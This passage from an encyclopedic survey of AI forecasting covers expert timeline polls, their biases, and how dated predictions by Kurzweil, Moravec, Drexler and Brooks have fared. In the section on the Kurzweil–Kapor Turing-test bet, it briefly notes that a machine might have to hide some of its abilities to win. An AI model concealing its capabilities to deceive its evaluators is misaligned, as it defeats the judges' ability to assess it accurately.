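| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The combined date of 2040 is the same as the AGI group's and eight to ten years earlier than any other group's, partly because 72 of the 170 answers came from the AGI conferences. On its own, the combined figure makes the field seem more optimistic than its most-cited members were.

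Both groups expected human-level machines around the middle of the century, but they disagreed more about what would happen next. The median AGI conference attendee gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years of reaching human level, while the median among the most-cited authors was 50%.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought Bostrom's respondents were a poor guide to expert opinion. He polled the fellows of the AAAI, senior researchers whom the association had honoured for their work, and published the results in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought people would achieve it. Of 193 fellows, 80 answered. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni concluded that 92.5% of respondents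 considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that November that the two polls hardly conflicted, because "more than 25 years" covers 2045 as well as 2500. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's poll gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2050 and superintelligence a 50% chance within 30 years after that, so most of them would probably have chosen "more than 25 years" too. Etzioni also claimed in his article's title that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat, but he had asked the fellows only about timing, and someone who expects superintelligence in 40 years can still worry about it.

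The reply accounts for the two-thirds who chose "more than 25 years" better than for the quarter who chose "never". Only about 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said that human-level AI would never have a 50% chance of existing. The fellows were asked about superintelligence, which is harder to achieve, but a larger share of them still seem to have rejected the idea outright.

### Experts, the public and published predictions

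Toby Walsh (2017) found in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that experts in AI and robotics typically expected human-level performance decades later than non-experts did. He surveyed 200 AI researchers, 101 robotics researchers and 548 readers of The Conversation, a news website written by academics. The median AI researcher gave a 50% chance by 2061, the median roboticist by 2065 and the median reader by 2039. The median dates for a 90% chance were 2109 for AI researchers, 2118 for roboticists and 2060 for readers, so the readers gave a 90% chance by about the time the experts gave 50%.

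Walsh's readers chose to take part and were probably more interested in AI than most people. The poll is good evidence that experts were more cautious than outsiders who followed the subject, but weaker evidence about people who had never thought about it.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied predictions that people had chosen to publish and found no clear difference between experts' dates for human-level AI and other people's. *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, which first appeared in 2012, drew on 257 statements about AI, the earliest from 1950, of which 95 gave a usable date for human-level AI. More than a third of the predictions placed it 15 to 25 years ahead, and those that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet come.

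One explanation is that the expert group contained both AGI enthusiasts and their more cautious colleagues, and averaging them together hid their disagreement. AI Impacts later corrected the collection and divided the predictors more finely. It found that AGI researchers and futurists had given similarly early dates, while other AI researchers had given later ones. A collection of published predictions also leaves out most people who expect AI in several centuries or never, because they seldom announce a date.

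*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the cluster of predictions 15 to 25 years ahead "moving horizon" bias, but notes that the data are limited. A date in that range is close enough to interest an audience and far enough away that nobody will soon prove it wrong. Someone may also give such a date simply because they think the problem is hard but solvable.

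Armstrong and Sotala used the same collection to test the Maes–Garreau claim. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, had noticed in the early 1990s that colleagues who expected people to upload their minds tended to expect it around the time they themselves would turn 70. Kevin Kelly later named the pattern after her and the journalist Joel Garreau. In Kelly's version, people predict that a technology they welcome will arrive at the latest date still within their own lifetimes. Glenn Zorpette made much the same accusation in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008.

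To test this, Armstrong and Sotala compared the number of years until each predicted date with the number of years the predictor could expect to live:

gap = years until predicted AI − expected remaining years of life

A 50-year-old who can expect 30 more years and predicts AI in 28 has a gap of −2 years. The gaps were spread widely, with no cluster near zero, whereas the Maes–Garreau claim implies that most would lie just below it. Many predictions did fall within the predictor's lifetime, but that is weak evidence of wishful thinking, since any prediction of AI in 20 years falls within the expected lifetime of a typical 40-year-old. Kurzweil's best-known date, 2045, also fits the claim poorly, because he was born in 1948 and would be 97 that year, though he also expected medicine to extend his life.

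The test cannot rule out that some people's hopes affected the dates they predicted. Maes had noticed the pattern among a small circle of enthusiasts, but the test covers the whole collection, in which people who hoped to upload their minds were a minority.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The best record of how researchers' views changed comes from four surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. She dates them to 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. She and her colleagues asked people who had recently published at leading AI conferences when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is much stricter than Müller and Bostrom's definition, which required machines only to do most jobs as well as a typical human.

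AI Impacts conducted the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The table's figures for that survey come from an account of it on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Year of survey | Answers analysed | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
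|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The first report on the 2022 survey, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), gave 2059 instead of 2060, a trivial difference compared with the uncertainty in the answers.

Between 2016 and 2024, researchers' forecast for human-level AI moved from 2061 to 2042, and the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. If they had always put it the same distance ahead, the date would have moved to 2069. Their latest forecast falls within Armstrong and Sotala's range of 15 to 25 years, but a habit of always saying "about twenty years" does not explain it, because they expected a much longer wait in 2016.

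Almost all of the change came after 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* notes that the 2023 survey followed a year of broad progress that included the launch of ChatGPT. The researchers had also invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of two, but respondents from the new ones gave similar answers, so the wider sample does not account for the earlier date.

Researchers changed their forecasts less for particular tasks. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and the 2023 surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a good history essay, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. This is compatible with the 13-year shift in the overall date, because a task already expected within ten years cannot move 13 years earlier. But someone who forecasts task by task might have moved the overall date less. Some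 researchers may have been responding to a general impression that AI was advancing quickly.

The published dates are not the answers of a typical researcher. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve Fᵢ(t) to them, showing the probability that respondent i gives to HLMI by year t. They then averaged the curves of all n respondents:

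F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] ÷ n

The published date is the year when F(t) reaches 50%. Suppose one researcher gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2030 and is practically certain of it by 2040, while another sees almost no chance before 2100. Their average reaches 50% around 2040, which is neither researcher's own 50% date. The more researchers disagree, the less closely the published date matches their individual forecasts.

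AI researchers disagree widely about when to expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), partly according to their background. In Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected it in about 30 years, while those with one from North America expected it in 74. The Asian-educated group also gave the earlier forecast in the team's two later surveys. The 2016 gap was twice as large as the one Walsh found between AI experts and the public.

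### How the question moves the answer

The forecast dates for tasks and for occupations should be close together, because jobs consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can do every job. Yet in 2023 the date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks, down from 104 years in 2022. The forecast chance that machines could do every occupation reached 10% only in 2037, ten years after the same point for HLMI.

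Grace and colleagues assigned respondents to the two questions at random, so the 1,714 who answered about tasks and the 774 who answered about occupations should have held similar views. But only those asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first had to estimate when machines could replace a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may have reminded them how much a machine would have to do, in which case their later date reflects more careful thought. Or their date may be too late, because they had just spent time looking for the hardest case. Grace and colleagues do not know which explanation is right.

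AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests combining the answers to both questions. On that reading, researchers in 2023 saw a 20% chance that machines would be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. This range is harder to quote than a single year, but using it avoids treating one of two contradictory answers as correct.

A smaller change in wording also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents estimated years for fixed probabilities ("In how many years will there be a 50% chance?"), and the rest estimated probabilities for fixed years ("What is the chance within 20 years?"). In 2023 the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second. That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023.

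The shift between the two surveys was still real, because Grace and colleagues mixed the two forms in the same way both times. Even the later of the two answers in 2023, 34 years, was sooner than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022. Comparisons within the series are therefore much safer than comparisons between polls with different questions. Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors said 2050 and Walsh's AI experts said 2061, but nobody can tell whether researchers became more cautious or Walsh reached different ones.

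Readers can also mistake a forecast of experts' opinions for a forecast of events. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It asked them what share of the panel would say in 2030 that reality most resembled a "rapid progress" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarised this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen, but an expert could be nearly certain that it won't happen and still expect a quarter of the panel to say that it has. According to a comment on FRI's *Introducing LEAP*, the report had used similar wording until a reader objected and FRI corrected it.

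### Did researchers expect an intelligence explosion?

Grace and her colleagues also asked about the intelligence explosion, the step that the AAAI panel of 2008–09 had doubted most. Respondents read a version of the argument in which AI systems do nearly all research and development, and the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. They then rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct.

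*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the answers from 2016:

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

Half of the respondents thought the argument was probably wrong, and only 29% rated it likely or better. But 74% gave it more than a 20% chance of being right. The AAAI panel's scepticism was thus common in the wider field, but far from universal.

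In 2022 and 2023 the median answer was "about even". The median respondent in 2023 also gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within 30 years. The chance of machines vastly better than people in every profession was put at 10% within two years and 60% within 30. The 2016 figures were the same, except that the 60% was then 50%. Between 2016 and 2023 researchers brought their forecast for HLMI forward by 14 years, but they hardly changed their minds about what would follow. Most expected something closer to Moravec's slow transition than to Vinge's runaway lasting days or months.

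The answers are only loosely consistent. Many respondents gave an even chance that an argument for a tenfold acceleration within five years was "broadly correct", but only a small chance of dramatic effects within two years. The different time spans explain part of the gap. The question about the argument was also vaguer, because people can call an argument "broadly correct" without accepting the exact speed of the acceleration.

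Interviews give a better idea of how researchers nearer the leading companies thought about it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, some at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and others at universities. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They agreed that AI agents would gradually turn from assistants into independent AI developers, but disagreed about what would happen after that. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable systems for internal use, in which case outsiders might not notice an acceleration when it began. The sample was too small and selective to measure how common these views were, but the interviews show that by 2025 leading researchers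 were discussing Good's feedback loop as a practical problem.

### Who answers

People who care about a subject are more likely to answer questions about it. In an extreme example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was around 50%. The median among researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey was 5%. These estimates concern danger, but people who choose to attend an event on AI risk or an AGI conference can also differ from the field about timing.

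AI Impacts avoided this problem by inviting everyone on a list of authors, but most did not reply. In a comment on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader argued that researchers unconcerned about AI's risks might never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also suggested that the survey might be biased towards alarm.

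A short calculation shows how strong such a bias would need to be. Suppose that 30% of the researchers on a list expect HLMI by a certain date, but 50% of those who reply do. If a is the response rate of people who expect it by then, and b the rate of everyone else, then

0.3a = 0.7b, so a = 2.33b

With an overall response rate of 10%, as in the 2024 survey, a would be about 17% and b about 7%. A gap that large between people who find the subject exciting and people who find it silly is plausible, but there is no direct evidence of it.

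Grace and colleagues checked whether some groups of researchers were more likely than others to respond in 2023, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This eases concern about bias in the traits they could observe, but they could not observe the opinions of people who did not reply. The falling response rate makes this possible bias more of a problem. It also makes the trend harder to interpret, because a sample with a 10% response rate may differ from one with a 21% rate even if nobody has changed their mind.

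Another bias probably works in the opposite direction. According to Portfolio, the report on the 2024 survey says that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because their employers have been publishing less and less at the conferences that AI Impacts took its list from. If those researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, this bias makes the survey's date too late for the profession as a whole, but nobody knows whether it is larger than the other bias.

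### Where the groups stood in 2026

The AAAI surveyed its community again in 2025 for its presidential panel on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up existing methods would produce AGI. The question was about the method, not when AGI would arrive, but newspapers took the result as a sign that researchers expected AGI to be far away.

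Some AI researchers think AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough but still expect it soon, according to a small poll from October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that Cybernews asked 103 people who had worked on AI papers about AGI, defined as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Some 22.3% said it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% within three to five, for a total of 66%. But 52.4% said AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% of respondents must have said both that it needs a breakthrough and that it exists or will within five years. The poll's sample is too small, and its definition of AGI too loose, to compare with the AI Impacts results.

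The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) provides the best comparison of experts with other groups. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it questioned its experts, members of the public and a group of superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of a person.

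The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Without that condition, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and an even chance no earlier than about 2057.

This is later than the AI Impacts date of 2042, even though FRI's definition leaves out physical work, which should make it easier to meet. One reason may be that FRI requires a product on sale and a panel that agrees about it, while HLMI only has to be feasible. Another may be that *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) counts economists as experts, along with computer scientists and technologists, so its results do not represent AI researchers alone.

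FRI's published summary compares all three groups' forecasts on a test by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, but gives no AGI date for the public. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured in hours of work for a human expert. Asked when a model would reach eight hours, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Portfolio adds that the public expected less progress than the experts did in 71% of the panel's forecasts. In Walsh's 2017 poll, by contrast, non-experts had expected human-level machines decades earlier than experts did.

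This reversal may partly reflect who was surveyed, since Walsh's outsiders were readers interested in AI. The public's answers to FRI are also hard to reconcile with each other. The median member of the public expected a model to reach three hours by the end of 2026, close to the experts' 3.4. Going from three hours to eight by 2037 would mean doubling only about once every seven years. Few people who had compared the two questions would have expected such an abrupt slowdown, so the 2037 date may reflect unfamiliarity with the test more than a considered view of AI.

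The heads of the leading AI companies expect AGI far sooner than any of these groups do. According to Wladawsky-Berger's summary of FRI's findings, leaders of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. Predicting early dates helps them attract investors and staff, but they also see unreleased models before anyone else does. There is no comparable survey of their employees, so evidence of what people inside the laboratories expect comes mainly from executives and others who choose to speak.

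Some AI researchers, as well as outsiders, used to forecast that human-level machines would arrive soon, so the usual account that such forecasts once came from outsiders and now come from insiders is only partly right. Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky were not academic AI researchers, but Solomonoff, Moravec and Shane Legg were, as were many people at the AGI conferences. Those who forecast an early arrival were often on the edge of the field rather than outside it. Some of them then moved to its centre without changing their dates, as Legg did when he co-founded DeepMind. Other researchers, such as Geoffrey Hinton, had been at the centre all along and came to expect human-level machines sooner than they once had. The AI Impacts surveys show that ordinary researchers also moved their forecasts earlier.

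The most alarmed forecasters are still a fairly small group, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes. Some of them, including Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027. Academics are more reluctant to give dates. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), whose author was among the academic researchers at an AI safety event that October, traces this caution to the AI winters and the overpromising that preceded them. But academics who avoid giving dates may still expect human-level machines soon. The author now finds it very hard to name a concrete task that researchers would confidently say AI won't manage for a long time. Some of the author's colleagues say that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, but they seem to live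 as they did before.

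## How accurate have the dated predictions been?

Believers in a singularity forecast the growth of computing power fairly well, but they usually expected machines, medicine and society to change sooner than they did. Sceptics did better on robots and worse on language. Many of the best-known predictions are not yet due, and some sceptics never gave a date.

The table applies the same rule to both sides. A prediction is right if what it describes happened by the stated date, taking the words in their ordinary sense. A claim that something will not happen before a certain year is wrong if it happens sooner. For a sceptic, Rodney Brooks has been unusually willing to give dates. He published a long list of predictions on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed it every year since, with an extra update in mid-2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026).

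| Forecaster | Prediction | Due | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is more probable than not | 2000 | Wrong |
| Drexler, 1986 | Machines that build things atom by atom | 2016 | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1988 | A $10 million supercomputer does 10¹³ operations per second | 2010 | Right |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | Home computers do 10¹⁴ instructions per second | Before 2030 | Roughly right |
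| Kurzweil, 1999 | A $4,000 computer does 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second | 2019 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Life expectancy passes 100 | 2019 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 2002 | A machine passes a long Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| AAAI panel, 2009 | An intelligence explosion is unlikely | None | Nobody can score it |
| Legg, 2009 | AGI, most likely in 2025, with a 90% chance between 2018 and 2036 | 2036 | Open |
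| Brooks, 2018 | Electric cars stay below 30% of US sales | Until 2027 | Almost certainly right |
| Brooks, 2018 | No driverless taxis with free choice of stops in a major US city | Until 2032 | Wrong, though Brooks disputes it |

Good said only that his prediction was "more probable than not" to come true, so his miss counts against him less than it seems to. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. If Good meant 51%, he scores 0.51² = 0.26. If he had said 90%, he would have scored 0.81, and a sceptic who said 10% would have scored 0.01.

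### Hardware

Moravec's 1988 forecast came true about seven years early. In 2003 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Apple desktop computers into a supercomputer that cost about $5 million and passed 10¹³ operations per second. By 1998 Moravec had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10¹⁴ instructions per second, and he expected home computers to reach it before 2030. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999 and does about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per second. Instructions and arithmetic operations are not quite the same, but the forecast was very close for one made 27 years earlier.

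Kurzweil did worse because he set a higher target. In 1999 he put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and expected a supercomputer to match it by about 2009 and a $4,000 computer by 2019. The fastest supercomputer of 2009 ran at a little under a tenth of that speed, and others reached it within a few years. Personal computers fell much further short. An Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 could do about 1.1 × 10¹³ operations per second, about 1/1,800 of the target. Adjusted for inflation, Kurzweil's $4,000 was about $6,000 in 2019, and that much spent on graphics cards would still have fallen short by a factor of about 200.

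Moravec's prediction looks right and Kurzweil's looks wrong for the same computers because the two used different estimates of the brain's computing power. Moravec forecast the growth of computing power well, but nobody has settled which estimate of the brain is correct, so it is still unclear whether home computers have matched it.

Parity has also turned out to matter less than either man expected. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4. At Moravec's rate for one brain, that would take

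2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10¹¹ seconds, or more than 6,000 years

Moravec estimated only the computing power needed to run a capable program. A machine as powerful as a brain could run such a program long before it could have trained one.

Vinge had said that hardware performance would begin levelling off in the early 2000s if no singularity was coming. Single-processor speed did stall around 2005, but because of heat rather than the design complexity he had in mind, and manufacturers kept total performance growing by putting many processors side by side. Vinge passed this test, but it was not a hard one, since many people who expected no singularity also expected computers to keep improving.

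### Kurzweil's marks, from himself and from others

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil reviewed forecasts from several of his books, including all 147 that he counted for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 127 of those 147 correct, or 86%. He repeated the figure to Fortune (2017) and added that 78% were right to the year. Asked in that interview for a prediction that had failed, he named self-driving cars by 2009. In an earlier count, he had found 102 of 108 correct. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* found the scoring of his predictions difficult and contentious.

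Stuart Armstrong, who had studied published AI forecasts with Kaj Sotala, organised an independent assessment. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), he divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers marked them on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", though not all marked every statement. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, used the same scale and gave harsher marks. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 statements and 34 assessors, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported the results.

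| Assessors | Year predicted | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Part of the gap between 86% and 42% comes from how each man counted. If Kurzweil made four linked claims and the first failed, he might count one failure where Armstrong counted four. But this cannot explain most of the gap, because Armstrong had only 25 more statements than Kurzweil. Even if all 25 came from splitting Kurzweil's predictions and all were false, Kurzweil's 127 successes out of 172 would still be 74%.

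The larger cause is probably that Kurzweil read his vague sentences more generously than the volunteers did. He wrote his forecasts in the present tense, as descriptions of life in 2009, so a statement that people use some device could mean that nearly everyone does or that a few people do. Kurzweil tended to count a forecast as correct if the technology existed, while the volunteers often wanted it to be common. The volunteers may also not have known about new products, and Kurzweil may have thought they were more widespread than they were. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* proposed checking this by showing the volunteers Kurzweil's reasons and seeing how many changed their marks.

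Splitting predictions into parts can also raise a forecaster's score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One assessor marked the first part false and the second true, so Kurzweil got credit for half the prediction even though the only part that forecast a change was wrong.

The writer Dan Luu graded more strictly and gave Kurzweil 7%. Some of that difference could come from requiring every part of a prediction to hold. If a prediction has three independent parts, each with a 42% chance of being right, all three will be right only about 7% of the time (0.42³). The parts of a real prediction are seldom independent, so the close match with Luu's figure is a coincidence, but the example shows how two honest graders of the same book can differ by a factor of six.

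It is hard to judge skill from any of these percentages without a comparison. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance, because many of the predictions were specific, but he had no equally detailed list from another forecaster of 1999. Easy predictions also raise a score. For example, the statement about 2019 that the volunteers rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue. The second-highest-rated statement was more impressive. It predicted that people would have nearly unbreakable encryption but that databases would record almost every move they made. The 34 assessors were unanimous on only five statements, all about virtual reality or lifelike remote presence, and they judged all five false.

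Kurzweil's defenders argue that he is right about what will happen and merely early. He once suggested a measure that suits this defence. Alan Turing had predicted in 1950 that machines would pass his test in about 50 years. In a passage that appears under the name of his company, Kurzweil Technologies, Kurzweil wrote that if they passed between 2020 and 2070, Turing would be off by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.4, which was "not bad". The measure is

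error = actual wait ÷ predicted wait

If one of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 comes true in 2039, he is off by a factor of two, and so is Good if an ultraintelligent machine arrives in 2035. This measure is reasonable for someone who foresaw an invention but misjudged the pace. However, a prediction never counts as wrong under this measure, and its error only grows slowly until the event happens.

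### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil's bet that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 is much harder to reinterpret. He and Kapor made the $20,000 bet in 2002 on Long Bets, a website where people stake money for charity on long-range predictions.

Their rules call for three judges, one machine and three human candidates. Each judge exchanges typed messages with each of the four candidates for two hours, a total of 24 hours. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the machine's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three human candidates.

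No winner had been announced by October 2026. Shorter tests have favored Kurzweil. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego reported in 2025 that when the researchers had told GPT-4.5 to play a humanlike character, judges who chatted with it and a person for five minutes picked the model as the human 73% of the time. A two-hour test gives a judge far more chances to catch a contradiction or notice that a candidate knows too much. A machine may have to hide some of its abilities to win, so even a pass would not confirm Kurzweil's larger claim that AI will do everything a person can do by 2029.

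### Seven Extropians

In 1995 seven Extropians, including Eric Drexler and Nick Szabo, estimated when people would achieve things such as indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that consume asteroids. In Tabarrok's review of their answers, Drexler's were the least accurate. He expected that by 2026 there would be full nanotechnology, revival of people frozen after death, uploaded minds, and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system, but none of these exists.

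That was Drexler's second miss on nanotechnology. According to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (2022), he had predicted in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* that people would have assemblers within 30 years. These would work roughly like fast 3-D printers that place individual atoms. The same book correctly predicted a worldwide hypertext system within a decade, which arrived as the World Wide Web. The Web needed new software for computers and networks that people already had, while assemblers needed an entirely new way of making things and, as Finney had warned, a first assembler to build the others.

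Some of Drexler's admirers use the same defence as Kurzweil's admirers. They argue that if everything on Drexler's list happened in the next 30 years, his timing would be off by only a factor of two. Another reader strongly doubted that more than one item on the list would happen in that time.

### The sceptics

In 2009 the AAAI panel judged an intelligence explosion unlikely but gave no date or probability, so its judgement fits almost any outcome. The panel was right if it meant within ten years, but if it meant this century, the outcome won't be known for decades. David McAllester, the panel member who did expect a singularity, made a prediction that is easier to test. He expected easy conversation with computers first, which language models have since brought, and then a chain reaction of self-improvement, for which his deadline is still a few years away.

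The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI from the 1960s onwards. According to Kurzweil, he said he would admit that he had been wrong for his whole career if a machine fooled him in a Turing test. He died in 2017, before a serious test was possible. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined Dreyfus's criticism and Kurzweil's forecasts among five case studies, and found expert judgement about AI timelines to be poor.

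Brooks made far more predictions that others can check. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had "held up pretty well" and that he had been a little too optimistic overall. In his mid-year update, he judged seven more before their dates had arrived and counted six as right. Electric cars, for example, made up less than 8.5% of American sales in 2025, so they have almost no chance of reaching 30% before 2027. He had also predicted that no robot would be able to help elderly people with several physical tasks before 2028, and he had yet to see one do even a single such task reliably. He counted the seventh as wrong because space companies were not flying tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, as he had expected.

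Most of these predictions have the form "no earlier than" a given date. Such a prediction is correct if the technology arrives after that date or never arrives, so it is safer than predictions like Kurzweil's. Making one still took some judgement, because in 2018 many people expected much faster progress on cars and robots.

Brooks had more trouble with predictions that new technology may have proved wrong. He wrote that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has offered one to the public in San Francisco since 2024. Brooks replies that people were promised cars that drive themselves, whereas Waymo's staff advise its cars from a distance. His objection has some merit, because during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many cars stopped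 at dark traffic lights and sent requests for human confirmation, and the backlog of requests helped to block the streets. But his prediction did not mention remote help, and passengers do travel without a driver. Brooks and Kurzweil both interpret their predictions in their own favour, Kurzweil by reading his loosely to show that something has arrived and Brooks by reading this one strictly to show that it has not.

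Brooks predicted that the "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He now counts language models as that next big thing, and says he was lucky with the date and had no idea what it would be. However, language models are a product of deep learning, so a much more successful form of that technology emerged in 2023 rather than the successor he had predicted.

Recent forecasts by specialists have erred in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that results on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, suggested that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This is good evidence about tests that a program can take on a computer, but it does not show that experts also underestimate how fast robots will improve or companies will change.

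### Capabilities and social effects

Forecasters also got the order of events wrong. Moravec was right about computing power, but *The Age of Robots* (1993) again put human-like reasoning last, long after robots had matched the senses and movements of reptiles. Instead, programs learned to write essays, prove theorems and produce working software while robots still struggled in ordinary houses. Brooks, who co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, wrote in 2026 that nobody had yet shown, even in a laboratory, a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter.

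The signs Vinge expected of an approaching singularity have a mixed record. He had heard comic-book writers worry about how to impress readers when ordinary technology could show anything, and he expected other creative people to face similar problems. Illustrators now commonly make this complaint about programs that generate images from written descriptions. Language models can do some of the work of programmers and translators, which fits the automation he expected, but mass unemployment has not followed. American unemployment averaged 6.9% in 1993 and 3.6% in 2023. Vinge's argument offered no way to predict how long most people would stay employed as machines took over more tasks.

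### Right for the wrong reason

Kurzweil predicted that in 2019 most meetings and most interactions between teachers and students would be remote. Both predictions were false in 2019 but came true in many places in 2020. The technology had been good enough for years, but people preferred to meet in person until a pandemic stopped them. A volunteer grading the predictions in 2020 might have credited Kurzweil with foreseeing a change that his theory did not explain.

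Kurzweil made his forecasts by extrapolating hardware trends, but his software predictions were more accurate. Another commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software, such as automatic captions and translation during conversations. He expected computers to be built from carbon nanotubes, but they were built from silicon. He correctly expected massively parallel neural networks, but he also expected evolutionary algorithms to share the work, and they didn't.

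Sceptics can be lucky in the same way. Someone who said in 2009 that there would be no human-level AI by 2020, because scientists would first have to understand the brain, got the date right. But anyone who kept relying on that reason would have been unprepared for language models.

In 2009, Shane Legg forecast that 2025 was the most likely year for AGI. That year passed without general agreement that anyone had built it, but his guess about layered networks came true within the ten years he had allowed.

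## How do historians and sociologists explain the idea's appeal?

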